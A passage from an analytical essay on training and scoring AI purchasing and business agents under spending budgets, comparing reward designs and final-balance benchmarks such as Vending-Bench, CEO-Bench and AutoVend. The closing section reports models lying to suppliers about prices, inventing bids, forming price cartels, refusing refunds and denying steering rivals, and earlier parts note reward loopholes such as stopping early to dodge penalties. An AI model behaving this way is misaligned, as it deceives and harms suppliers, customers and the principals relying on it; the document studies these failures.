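The high rate was better on all three tests when calls were scarce, and the low rate was better when they were plentiful. With 15 calls allowed, the high-rate router used only 45 to 60 percent of them. Its input included its remaining balance, but it had learned a single level of frugality and kept to it whatever the cap, which lost it some successes here. A principal might, however, want a purchasing agent that doesn't spend more just because its allowance is generous.

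### The argument that soft budgets do better

A mathematical result supports the use of penalties. Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, study systems that pay for information before making a prediction, like a doctor who orders tests before making a diagnosis. A hard budget caps what the system can spend on each case, while a soft budget sets no cap but penalises the system for each unit it spends.

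They prove that the best soft-budget system makes predictions at least as good as those of the best hard-budget system if both spend the same on average. The proof is short. Let $\ell$ be a system's average prediction error, $c$ its average cost and $\alpha$ the penalty rate. The hard-budget system is also a possible choice for someone working under the soft budget, so the best soft-budget system must do at least as well on the combined score:

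$$\ell_{\text{soft}} + \alpha c_{\text{soft}} \le \ell_{\text{hard}} + \alpha c_{\text{hard}}.$$

If the average costs are equal, the cost terms cancel, which leaves $\ell_{\text{soft}} \le \ell_{\text{hard}}$. The advantage comes from spending less on easy cases and more on hard ones.

The headphones example shows the same thing. The best policy under a hard $100 limit always buys B, which costs $95 and has a value of 0.8. A policy that spends the same $95 on average can buy C in 58 percent of episodes and A in the rest, for an average value of 0.833. The proof is correct, but its measure of quality doesn't count it as a loss when the policy breaks the limit, which happens in 58 percent of episodes.

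The result also requires a penalty rate at which the best soft-budget system spends the same on average as the hard-budget one. In the headphones example, this happens only at the rate where A and C tie, and only if the agent mixes them in the right proportion. The result compares the best possible systems, which training may not find.

Aronsson and Chehreghani say that a hard budget is necessary when every case must obey a known limit, and that a soft one is suitable when cost can shift between cases. A shopper with $100 needs a hard budget, while a soft one suits an office manager who can spread an annual equipment budget over many purchases. They also warn against comparing soft-budget methods with hard-budget ones, since a soft-budget method may look better only because it could spend more on difficult cases. Comparisons of purchasing agents need the same care, because an agent that buys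 the $120 pair will usually satisfy more requirements than one that stays within $100.

### Can an agent learn under a hard budget?

Zhang and colleagues argue for penalties on more practical grounds. They argue that training directly on a hard budget is unstable, and they recommend training with a penalty and enforcing the limit after training.

The agent has to learn when to spend as well as how much. In a 20-step task where each step can include one expensive call and the budget is five calls, 21,700 of the roughly one million possible sequences stay within budget. Changing the budget by one call changes which sequences are allowed.

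Rewards can also become rare if an attempt earns one only when it succeeds and stays within budget. For example, if the agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and stays within budget in a tenth of those, about 96 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no reward, and the agent learns nothing from them.

Early in training, an agent spends money but rarely succeeds, so a learned price on spending can rise before the agent has learned what the money is good for. The easiest response is to always choose the cheap option, but then the agent no longer makes the expensive attempts that would have shown it when spending is worthwhile. A purchasing agent might even stop buying altogether. The price would then fall back to zero, but an agent that never buys gets no rewards from which it could learn to start again.

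A fixed penalty can cause a similar collapse when every attempt in a group fails. The cheapest failure then has the highest score, and the update makes the router more likely to repeat it. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained the router on examples of cheap successful runs. Then, during reinforcement learning, they compared each attempt with one of those runs as well as with the group average, so a cheap failure could not score above the baseline just because the others failed too.

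Zhang and colleagues did not train a router under a hard budget, so their argument is a prediction. Some earlier evidence fits it, since the smaller trip-planning model in Planner-R1 learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward that included the budget. But Sun and colleagues' search agents learned to search well under a hard budget, probably helped by seeing their balance early in training. The third part of the argument counts against learned prices rather than hard limits, so a developer who accepts it has a reason to prefer a fixed rate, or at least to start the learned price only after the agent can do the task.

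### Penalties that failed to hold a budget

The case against relying on penalties comes from simulations in which spending exceeded the limit. Besanson compared a penalty with a gate that blocks any step costing more than the remaining budget. The penalty rule allowed a step if its value was greater than the penalty rate times its cost. In a simulated planning job, spending under this rule jumped between two extremes as the rate changed. At high rates, the rule allowed only cheap steps and finished little of the work, and at low rates it allowed nearly everything and went over budget every time. No rate in between kept spending close to the budget. The headphones example shows the same kind of jump, from C to A at a rate of 0.0067.

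In a second simulation with random costs, Besanson chose the rate so that average spending matched the budget. The rule still exceeded the budget in 91.5 percent of runs, while the gate never did and used 99.9 percent of the money. If spending varied evenly around the budget, about half of the runs would go over, so the 91.5 percent figure probably depends partly on this particular simulation. The rule also didn't learn or account for the remaining budget. A trained agent that can see its balance might spend more slowly as the money runs out, so these results are better evidence about a fixed threshold than about reinforcement learning with a penalty.

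Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, trained an agent to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours, with a limit of 40 doses. Their main version showed the agent how many doses it had left and blocked any beyond the limit. To test what the limit contributed, they replaced it in one ablation with a penalty at a rate of 0.1.

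| Version | Doses in 24 hours | Time with blood sugar in target range |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 40, balance shown | 40.0 | 91.0% |
| Penalty only, balance hidden | 82.6 | 96.7% |

The agent with the penalty went 106.5 percent over the limit. It also controlled blood sugar better, so the extra doses were useful for the task itself. Mguni and colleagues conclude that no penalty rate can guarantee that an agent stays within a limit. Their experiment alone can't support that, because it changed several things at once. The agent lost the block and could no longer see how many doses remained, so it couldn't tell when it had reached 40. They also tried only one rate, in one training run with one simulated patient, and a higher rate might have reduced the number of doses. The result does show that a penalty chosen without testing can be far too weak.

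The same study includes a test closer to purchasing, in which agents order stock for a simulated business over 100 periods with random demand. The test kept the hard limit in place and examined whether adding a learned price on orders would help. A standard reinforcement-learning method met 98.6 percent of demand without the price and 61.5 percent with it. The results with the price had a standard deviation of 37 points across five runs, which suggests that some agents nearly stopped ordering while others did well. This fits the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe, although the price here was on the number of orders rather than their cost in dollars.

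The learned price did badly in the insulin test too, with blood sugar in the target range only 11.1 percent of the time. It is hard to judge the price from this result, because the same learning method reached only 12.6 percent without it. Both versions made only 100 policy updates, while the more successful methods made about 195,000 smaller ones.

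## A controlled comparison of budget rewards

The experiments above differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so it is hard to tell how much of any result comes from the spending rule. Lamb and colleagues come closest to a fair test. In October 2026 they reported training the same small language models in the same way with ten budget rewards. Their budgets are measured in steps, tokens or API calls (requests to other software), and the team leaves budgets in money to future work.

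One of the paper's environments simulates apps including Venmo, a payment service, where a $5 payment and a $500 payment would each use one API call. An agent that learns to save calls there does not learn to prefer the smaller payment.

### The same training for every reward

The models were the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 (parameters are the internal numbers that training changes). Most of the training was in AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital jobs by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. Each step is one block of code, and the agent uses its last step to declare the job finished. The other environment was BabyAI, a text game in which the agent moves around a grid, sees only the area in front of it and must find or move objects. The budget there is a number of messages, each of which can contain several moves.

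The comparison covers eight settings, with two model sizes each trained under three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI. Within a setting, a separate agent was trained on each reward, starting from the same model. There are eleven training objectives, including a baseline that rewards only task success.

Lamb and colleagues also based the AppWorld budgets on the baseline, using six percentiles of its step counts, from the 1st to the 90th. For the larger model, these budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. About 1% of the baseline's runs stayed within the smallest budget, and about 90% stayed within the largest.

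Each group of eight attempts shared one task and one budget, which was drawn at random from the six. The balance message after each turn showed the amount of any overspending. Under nine of the ten rewards, the agent could continue after exceeding its budget, up to 40 steps in AppWorld for the larger model and 50 for the smaller.

The main test used 168 new AppWorld tasks, with four attempts at each task for every budget. It measured natural compliance and success within budget.

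### One run, ten scores

Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 steps and solves its task in 25. Let $R$ be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 otherwise. Let $c$ be its spending as a share of the budget, here 1.25, and let $x = \max(0, c - 1)$ be the overrun, here 0.25. The ten rewards cover the enforced limits, graded limits, penalties and learned prices from the earlier sections.

Trunc enforces the limit with the cutoff described earlier. It ends the run before step 21, with the task unsolved, so the score is 0.

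*Graded limits.* Gate lets the agent finish, then scores the run 0 if it went over budget. Its formula is $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \le 1]$. Gate-Neg, from the Kimi K3 technical report, also subtracts 1 for going over, so the run scores −1.

Five of the rewards use fixed penalties. Linear-Cost, from a report on a DeepSeek model, penalizes every step from the first, so the run scores $1 - c/2$, or 0.38. Linear-Mag penalizes only the overrun and gives the run 0.88. Sigmoid-Gate also applies a penalty only above the limit, but the penalty follows a curve that rises towards a maximum of 1, and the run scores 0.76. Exp-Mag and Sigmoid are also curved. Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success as the overrun grows, and Sigmoid starts penalizing the agent before it reaches the limit.

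*Learned penalties.* Rate subtracts a penalty $\Lambda_B$ for any overrun. Dual subtracts a similar penalty plus Linear-Mag's penalty for the size of the overrun. Training adjusts a separate learned penalty for each of the six budgets, using the 5 percent chance constraint described earlier. The learned penalty starts at zero, so the run initially scores 1 under Rate and 0.88 under Dual. It can't exceed 1 for Rate or 0.5 for Dual, and at those maximums the scores are 0 and 0.38.

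The table gives the formulas, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the scores of four runs with a budget of 20 steps. The last two rows use the highest fine allowed.

| Reward | Formula | Solved in 15 steps | Gave up after 15 | Solved in 25 | Solved in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | $R$, with the run stopped at the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \le 1]$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
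| Gate-Neg | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \le 1] - \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Linear-Mag | $R - 0.5\min(1, x)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2x}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2x)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.62 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Rate | $R - \Lambda_B \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
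| Dual | $R - 0.5\min(1, x) - \Lambda_B \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

A principal who wants a strict spending limit would rather the agent give up within it than finish the job by exceeding it. Of the ten rewards, only Gate-Neg always scores the failure within budget above the overspending success. Gate and Trunc score them equally, and most of the others score the overspending success higher. This is deliberate in Rate and Dual, which cap the penalty so that an overspending success never scores below a failure within budget.

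Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid give the agent a higher score for spending less when it is already within the limit. Under Linear-Cost, solving the task in 10 steps scores 0.75 and solving it in 20 scores 0.5. The other eight rewards give both runs a score of 1.

The learned fines rise faster than they fall. For the larger model, each update changes the fine at a given budget by 0.06 times the difference between the share of runs over the limit and 5 percent. If every run goes over, Dual's fine reaches its maximum in nine updates. If every run then complies, the fine drops by 0.003 per update and would need 167 updates to return to zero, but training lasts only 120. An agent that overspends badly early in training therefore faces a substantial fine until the end.

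### What the agents learned

Before this training, the larger model solved 37 percent of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller model solved 19 percent. The larger model stayed within a token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Both models received the same instructions and balance messages as the trained agents, so seeing the budget was not enough to keep them within it.

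The stronger budget rewards beat the task-success baseline on both success within budget and natural compliance, although some rewards did worse than the baseline in some settings. The differences in success mostly shrank at large budgets, where the limit seldom constrained the agents.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual learned to do more in each step. They made about 1.9 API calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32, while the baseline made about one whatever its budget. A BabyAI agent with a budget of seven messages wrote "This should take 5 turns maximum, well within my 7 turn budget". It put a seven-move walk to a door into a single message and finished in four messages.

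This trick has no equivalent in shopping, because two $60 purchases cost $120 even if the agent makes them in one step. API call budgets are more like spending limits, since each call counts the same however the agent groups its calls. The agents used many more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the stated budget had little effect on how many they used. A purchasing agent should behave this way under a loose limit, though this is less desirable under a tight one, where the agent has to cut its spending or stop.

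### Which rewards did best

Lamb and colleagues summarize success within budget with a measure they call regret. At each budget, they calculate how many percentage points each reward's success rate falls below the highest one. They average these gaps over the budgets in a setting, then over the eight settings, so a reward that always came first would have a regret of zero.

| Reward | Kind | Highest success (% of budgets) | Within 2 points of the highest (%) | Regret (points) |
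|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price plus fixed penalty | 10.8 | 38.8 | 2.92 |
| Gate | Graded limit | 12.4 | 39.8 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Fixed penalty | 11.6 | 39.3 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Fixed penalty | 20.1 | 36.9 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | Fixed penalty | 14.0 | 39.2 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Fixed penalty | 7.8 | 22.9 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | Graded limit | 16.1 | 26.0 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned price | 3.1 | 26.0 | 7.46 |
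| Trunc | Enforced limit | 6.6 | 20.5 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Fixed penalty | 3.1 | 6.5 | 14.01 |

Linear-Mag's poor result is consistent with its small penalty for overspending. An agent that needs 25 steps for a task with a 20-step budget loses only 0.12 points by finishing, but a full point by stopping at the limit. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, so a success that goes over budget by any amount scores higher than a failure within budget.

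Dual combines Linear-Mag's charge for the size of an overrun with a learned fine, and did much better than either part alone. Lamb and colleagues say this is because each part works when the other can't. Suppose all eight attempts at a task go over a 10-step budget and all fail. The fine lowers every score by the same amount, so it cancels out when training compares the attempts with their average. The charge still distinguishes an overrun of two steps, which lowers the score by 0.1, from one of eight steps, which lowers it by 0.4. When some attempts comply and others don't, the fine separates them, even if the overruns are small.

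That can't be the whole explanation, because Gate also ignores the size of an overrun and still did far better than Rate. Rate may have done worse because its fine starts at zero, so early in training it gives full reward to runs that succeed but overspend, which Gate never does. Even if every run went over the limit, Rate's fine would take about 18 updates to reach its maximum.

*LACONIC* (2026), which trains language models to give shorter answers, also uses a learned penalty rate. Penalizing every token made its answers collapse into very short ones, so its final version applies no penalty until an answer exceeds its budget. Linear-Cost penalizes every step, yet it came third here. The difference may come from the penalty rate, which Linear-Cost fixes at a level where even the most expensive success never scores below a failure.

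Linear-Cost's result is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to save money as well as obey a limit, because the charge reduced its success only slightly. But regret is the same whether a task is solved in 10 of 20 steps or in all 20, so this ranking doesn't show which reward produces the most economical agent.

Overruns were usually fairly small under Gate and Gate-Neg, although both rewards treat small and large overruns the same. This may not hold for money, because a purchasing agent can go far over its limit in a single purchase. Steps are used one at a time, with a new balance message after each. The larger model also had to stop at step 40, so with a budget of 29 it could overrun by at most 38 percent.

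### Letting the agent go over in training

Gate and Trunc give nearly every run the same final score, yet Gate's regret is less than half of Trunc's. Suppose that with a budget of 20 steps, two of eight attempts succeed in time and the other six would run to 30 steps. The average score is 0.25 under both rewards, and each of those six attempts scores 0.25 below it. Under Gate, the update makes all 30 steps of those attempts less likely, including the ten taken after the warning that the budget had run out. Trunc ends each attempt at 20 steps, so its update can't make those later steps less likely.

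This account from Lamb and colleagues explains natural compliance better than it explains regret. Success within budget depends only on the first 20 steps, and both rewards penalize those steps equally. Training on the later steps might indirectly improve the earlier ones, because the same model weights produce both, but the study doesn't isolate that effect. Trunc also takes less computing, because it ends runs at the limit.

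Evidence from mathematics is more favorable to cutoffs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained models to solve competition problems and gave a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, the models scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half the problems. The researchers replaced these problems, along with those that received full marks on every attempt. They also changed how training scaled the scores and how much a single update could change the model. With these changes, the plain cutoff matched or beat more elaborate penalties.

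Their larger model's answers shrank from an average of 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five tests, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. The tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, so the model was keeping its answers short without being cut off. This shows that training with an enforced limit can shorten a model's answers even when that limit no longer applies, at least if the limit was the same every time. A shopper's limit changes with every request, and average answer length doesn't measure how often a model would exceed a limit stated in the prompt. Still, Trunc may have done worse than Gate partly because the training recipe suited it badly.

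### What Gate-Neg gives up

Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance, but its regret was 2.67 points higher than Gate's. For a principal with a firm spending limit, compliance matters more than regret.

The arithmetic of the reward suggests why it loses some successes. Suppose an agent with a token budget is one message away from finishing, and can't be sure that the message will fit. If it gives up now, it scores 0 under both rewards. If it writes the message, it scores 1 with probability $q$, when the message fits. Otherwise it goes over and scores 0 under Gate or −1 under Gate-Neg. The expected scores are

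$$\text{Gate: } q, \qquad \text{Gate-Neg: } q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1.$$

Under Gate, any chance of success is worth taking, but under Gate-Neg the agent should write the message only if it is more than 50 percent likely to fit. An agent trained with Gate-Neg therefore gives up on tasks it would have solved 40 percent of the time. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the negative score might make the agent hesitate near the limit.

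A shopper might well prefer the hesitant agent, because stopping to ask is often better than risking an unknown delivery fee that could push a purchase over the limit. But the experiment could not reward asking, because none of its budget rewards gives credit for reporting that a task won't fit the budget.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in a program that controls how long a model reasons. With a simple penalty for going over budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions it had not solved. The paper instead penalizes a wrong answer that leaves part of the budget unused as well as one that goes over, with no penalty for landing within 10 percent of the limit. This makes sense for reasoning, where the unused tokens might have led to the answer, but it would be harmful in shopping,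 because an agent that correctly bought nothing would lose points for leaving the money unspent.

### Unfamiliar budgets and tasks

The agents also limited their use under budgets they had not trained with. In AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues tested step and API-call budgets between, below and above the six training values, and token budgets only between them. The stronger rewards kept most of their advantage. Agents that had only memorized how much to use at each of the six training values would probably have done worse, so the stated budget does seem to affect behavior.

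The agents also ran with step budgets on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving apps that were new to them. Those trained with the stronger rewards still generally beat both the untrained model and the baseline, and Gate-Neg again generally complied best with the budgets. The larger model kept solving more tasks as its budget rose past 29 steps, the highest it had trained with.

The test furthest from the training tasks was ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. The agents had no further training and received budgets of 2 to 14 steps, although the smallest training budget had been 10. They largely kept their advantages over the untrained model and the baseline, and agents trained with Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant.

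Lamb and colleagues made ASTRA more like AppWorld by rebuilding its tools so that the agents could call them with Python code, and by keeping the instructions as similar as they could. The budget was still measured in steps. The test therefore shows that agents can carry over the habit of staying within a budget to new tasks, but it doesn't show that an agent that respects a limit of 10 steps would also respect a limit of $10.

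### How much the ranking can bear

Dual beat Gate by 0.41 points, a difference too small to mean much. Most of the rankings come from one training run per reward in each setting, with no confidence intervals. To see how much chance matters, Lamb and colleagues trained agents on two of the rewards twice more in one setting, with different random starting points. At middling budgets, the three Linear-Mag agents differed by about ten points and the three Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few. Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead at tight and middling budgets, but Linear-Mag could come out ahead at the loosest ones.

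The larger gaps are more reliable because they average over eight settings. Linear-Mag is probably a poor choice, and the advantage of Gate over Trunc may well be real. The top five are within 1.4 points of one another, so their order could easily change in a second run.

Along with the budget, every agent received advice on economizing, such as combining several API calls in one block of code, and an instruction to stay strictly within the limit. The prompt was the same for all the rewards, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But no experiment removed the advice, so it isn't known whether the rewards would work as well without it. This matters because people who ask an agent to buy headphones for at most $100 rarely include advice on how to economize.

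The Dual and Rate agents could also exceed the 5 percent target for overspending, because their fines stop rising at a maximum, however often the agent breaks the limit. Lamb and colleagues do not claim that the target holds, which is one reason they require a cutoff when a budget is strict.

The results also come from two sizes of one model family, both far smaller than the strongest current systems. *Towards Budget-Aware Agents* tests a related skill in five frontier models across four environments. Partway through a task, each model has to estimate how much more it will need to spend and whether it can still finish. The paper counts money among the budgets that agents face. An agent that can tell early that a job won't fit the budget could stop before spending most of it, though being able to forecast this doesn't mean it will stop. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of rewards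 on larger models yet, or published a reply to it.

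## Scoring a business by its final balance

All ten rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared need somebody to state a budget. A final-balance score doesn't. For an agent that starts with $M_0$,

$$\text{score} = M_0 + \text{revenue} - \text{spending}.$$

Scoring a business by its final balance also penalizes every dollar spent, with the penalty rate fixed at 1. Nobody has to guess what a dollar is worth to the user, because the business's spending and earnings go through the same account.

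### Money that has to come back

Suppose an agent running a vending machine can buy 100 sodas for $100 and sell them for $200, or buy 100 energy drinks for $230 and sell them for $350. The energy drinks cost more than twice as much, but they make a $120 profit instead of $100, so buying them gives a higher final balance and a better score. If the supplier raised the price of the energy drinks to $260, their profit would fall to $90 and buying the sodas would score better.

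The final balance is useless as a score for a shopping agent. If the agent has $100 to spend on headphones, it ends with $100 if it buys nothing, $40 if it buys pair A and $5 if it buys pair B. The headphones aren't resold, so the agent scores highest by not buying any. Adding their dollar value to the score would again require guessing what they are worth.

### Counting the stock or only the cash

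A business usually ends its run holding unsold goods, and the two versions of Vending-Bench score these differently. In the 2025 version, Backlund and Petersson added up the agent's cash, the cash still inside the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale purchase price. The agent paid $2 a day for the machine, and the run stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that frequently checked on things got through fewer simulated days.

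*Vending-Bench 2* comes from Andon Labs, the AI safety company that Backlund and Petersson founded. It runs for a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance alone. The prompt includes the rule that "unrealized potential profits do not count", which by its wording also excludes coins left in the machine on the last day.

Suppose that with ten days left, the agent can buy sodas for $1 each and sell them for $2, and that customers will buy 30 in that time.

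| Order | Change in cash | Change in cash plus stock at cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 30 sodas | +$30 | +$30 |
| 100 sodas | −$40 | +$30 |

The cash rule makes the agent match its last orders to what it can still sell. Under the 2025 rule, the 70 leftover sodas do not lower the score, and 7,000 would not either. Overpaying for them might not lower it either. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* mentions a run in which GPT-5.1 bought soda at $2.40 a can. If the price paid sets the value of the stock, each unsold can would still have counted as $2.40.

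On the last day, selling a $1 can for 50 cents adds 50 cents to the score under the cash rule and subtracts 50 cents under the 2025 rule. An agent under the cash rule should therefore empty the machine at almost any price, while one under the 2025 rule should keep goods that nobody will ever buy at full price.

Scoring by cash instead of net worth would have changed the 2025 results a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried the task. But only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and the runner-up, o3-mini, ended with more than the starting $500 in cash. It wasn't the run with the highest net worth, in which Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. None of Sonnet's other four runs made a profit by the cash rule.

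Neither rule describes what a principal wants if she will still own the machine after the run ends. She wants it stocked, with suppliers who trust her and customers who come back, and the cash rule counts none of that. A refund paid in the last week is a pure loss under that rule, since the customer has no time left to return. Extending the run confines this effect to a smaller part of the run but doesn't remove it.

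### When saving cash is a bad plan

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated subscription-software company, which takes much longer to earn back its spending than a vending machine, which does so in days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left after 500 simulated days. The run stops early if cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. Research takes days or weeks to pay off, subscription money arrives on billing cycles, and a bad decision may not lead customers to cancel until much later.

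A company with no customers has to lose money before it can make any, so the balance on day 50 doesn't show whether the money was invested sensibly or wasted. Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting spending and protecting its cash fairly early and did not finish above $1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, built up a cash reserve and then became passive. Its customer count dropped to zero partway through. Claude Fable 5 had a smaller customer base but kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run.

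Only Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished above the starting sum, and none did so reliably over three runs. A simple program that follows fixed rules beat every model. Caution isn't the same as good management here, but I wouldn't read the result as a defence of spending freely either. Many runs went bankrupt, and a hypothetical agent with no costs would have beaten most of the models.

The delay would matter even more in training. A developer who didn't want to wait 500 days for one number could reward the agent each week for the change in its balance. The weekly changes add up to the final balance minus the starting one, but reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, counting them for less the further off they are. With a discount of 1 percent a week, $130,000 received after 39 weeks counts as about $88,000, so the agent learns to turn down a $100,000 investment that would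 bring in that sum.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a slower-moving business, but includes stock in the score. It gives one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 days, in a simulator that draws on sales records from a real vending company. The score is cash plus all unexpired stock, valued at cost, wherever it is. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse and cost rent while they are stored there, so hoarding gradually lowers the score, whereas it carries no penalty under the 2025 Vending-Bench rule.

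| Agent | Average final score (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Share of machine-days with an empty machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | none after day 15 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 1.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 25.21% |

Sonnet wasted the least stock of any model, so it would have come first if the grader had scored only waste. But it finished with less than a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's total assets, partly because a machine stood empty a quarter of the time. The best thing about scoring the final balance is that it counts lost sales as well as spoiled goods.

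A business's final balance doesn't include the cost of running the agent. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, while its assets grew 2.9 times as much. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's average final balance was $1,087 higher. If the profits had been real, the owner would have gained $381 by using Astra instead of GPT-6 Sol, after paying for the model.

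### Losses that stop at zero

Final-balance scores can also reward reckless bets if the lowest possible score is zero. Suppose an agent has a safe plan that ends the year at $600. It also has a gamble that ends at $1,400 or at a $400 debt, with equal odds. If the grader records any debt as zero, the gamble is worth

$$0.5 \times 1400 + 0.5 \times 0 = 700$$

on average, and the agent should take it. If the debt counts, the gamble is worth

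$$0.5 \times 1400 + 0.5 \times (-400) = 500,$$

and the agent should take the safe plan. Nothing about the business has changed except that in the first case the $400 falls on somebody who isn't in the score, such as a supplier or the principal.

With a floor at zero, the size of the debt doesn't affect the score. If the debt were $40,000 instead of $400, the gamble would still score 700 on average, although its true average would be a loss of $19,300. The incentive to gamble is strongest for an agent that is already failing. If it has $20 left and expects to go bankrupt anyway, it gives up almost nothing by betting the $20 on an unlikely win and ordering more on credit.

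A bankruptcy rule can create this floor unintentionally. If a run stops as soon as the money is gone, a company that fails owing $5 and one that fails owing $50,000 may get the same or nearly the same score unless the grader subtracts their debts. Even then, the cash figure probably won't include refunds owed to customers or services they have paid for but not received.

Shi and colleagues avoid the floor by telling the agent in its prompt that cash can go negative without ending the run, and that debt reduces the score yuan for yuan. An agent with 40,000 yuan that orders 50,000 yuan of drinks has −10,000 in cash and 50,000 in stock, so its score is still 40,000. This rule counts the full loss if a gamble fails, but it makes borrowing too attractive. The agent pays only rent on the extra stock, while a real lender would also charge interest on the debt.

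Counting the debt makes the score accurate on average, but not cautious. If the good outcome were $1,700 instead of $1,400, the gamble would be worth $650 on average even after subtracting the debt, and would score higher than the safe $600. A large company could reasonably take that bet many times over. A principal whose whole savings are the $500 in the account probably shouldn't. Andon Labs' leaderboard can also rank models by the geometric mean of their balances, which multiplies the n balances together and takes the nth root, so one run that ends near zero greatly lowers the average. The gamble with the floor scores zero under that measure. The geometric mean doesn't work with negative balances, however, so debts need either a floor or some other measure.

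### How the models earned their balances

Andon Labs has published a series of posts about how models behave in Vending-Bench 2. Some of the behavior occurred in solo runs, where the agent deals with simulated suppliers and customers. The rest occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, but each still has its own score.

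| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Price cartels, invented bids, ignored refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, no cartels |
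| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels, invented quotes, lied about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten (under $7,343) | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten (under $7,343) | Price cartels, a lie to a supplier |

The leaderboard averages are over five runs per model. Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 six times each.

**Lies to suppliers.** Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is a sensible standard because models often misremember prices. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors had quoted it much lower prices for chips and cans, but Andon Labs found no such quotes, according to the business magazine Inc. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told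 a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and not received. The new supplier matched the lower price. At 3,000 cans a year, the lie would save $1,050, more than a tenth of the model's average balance. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could match $2.45, and two steps later told a different supplier that the first was already charging $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also cited a price its supplier had never quoted. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had found lying to suppliers.

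In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one run in which Opus 4.8 wondered whether it might be reported for collusion, noticed that no rule forbade it, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent.

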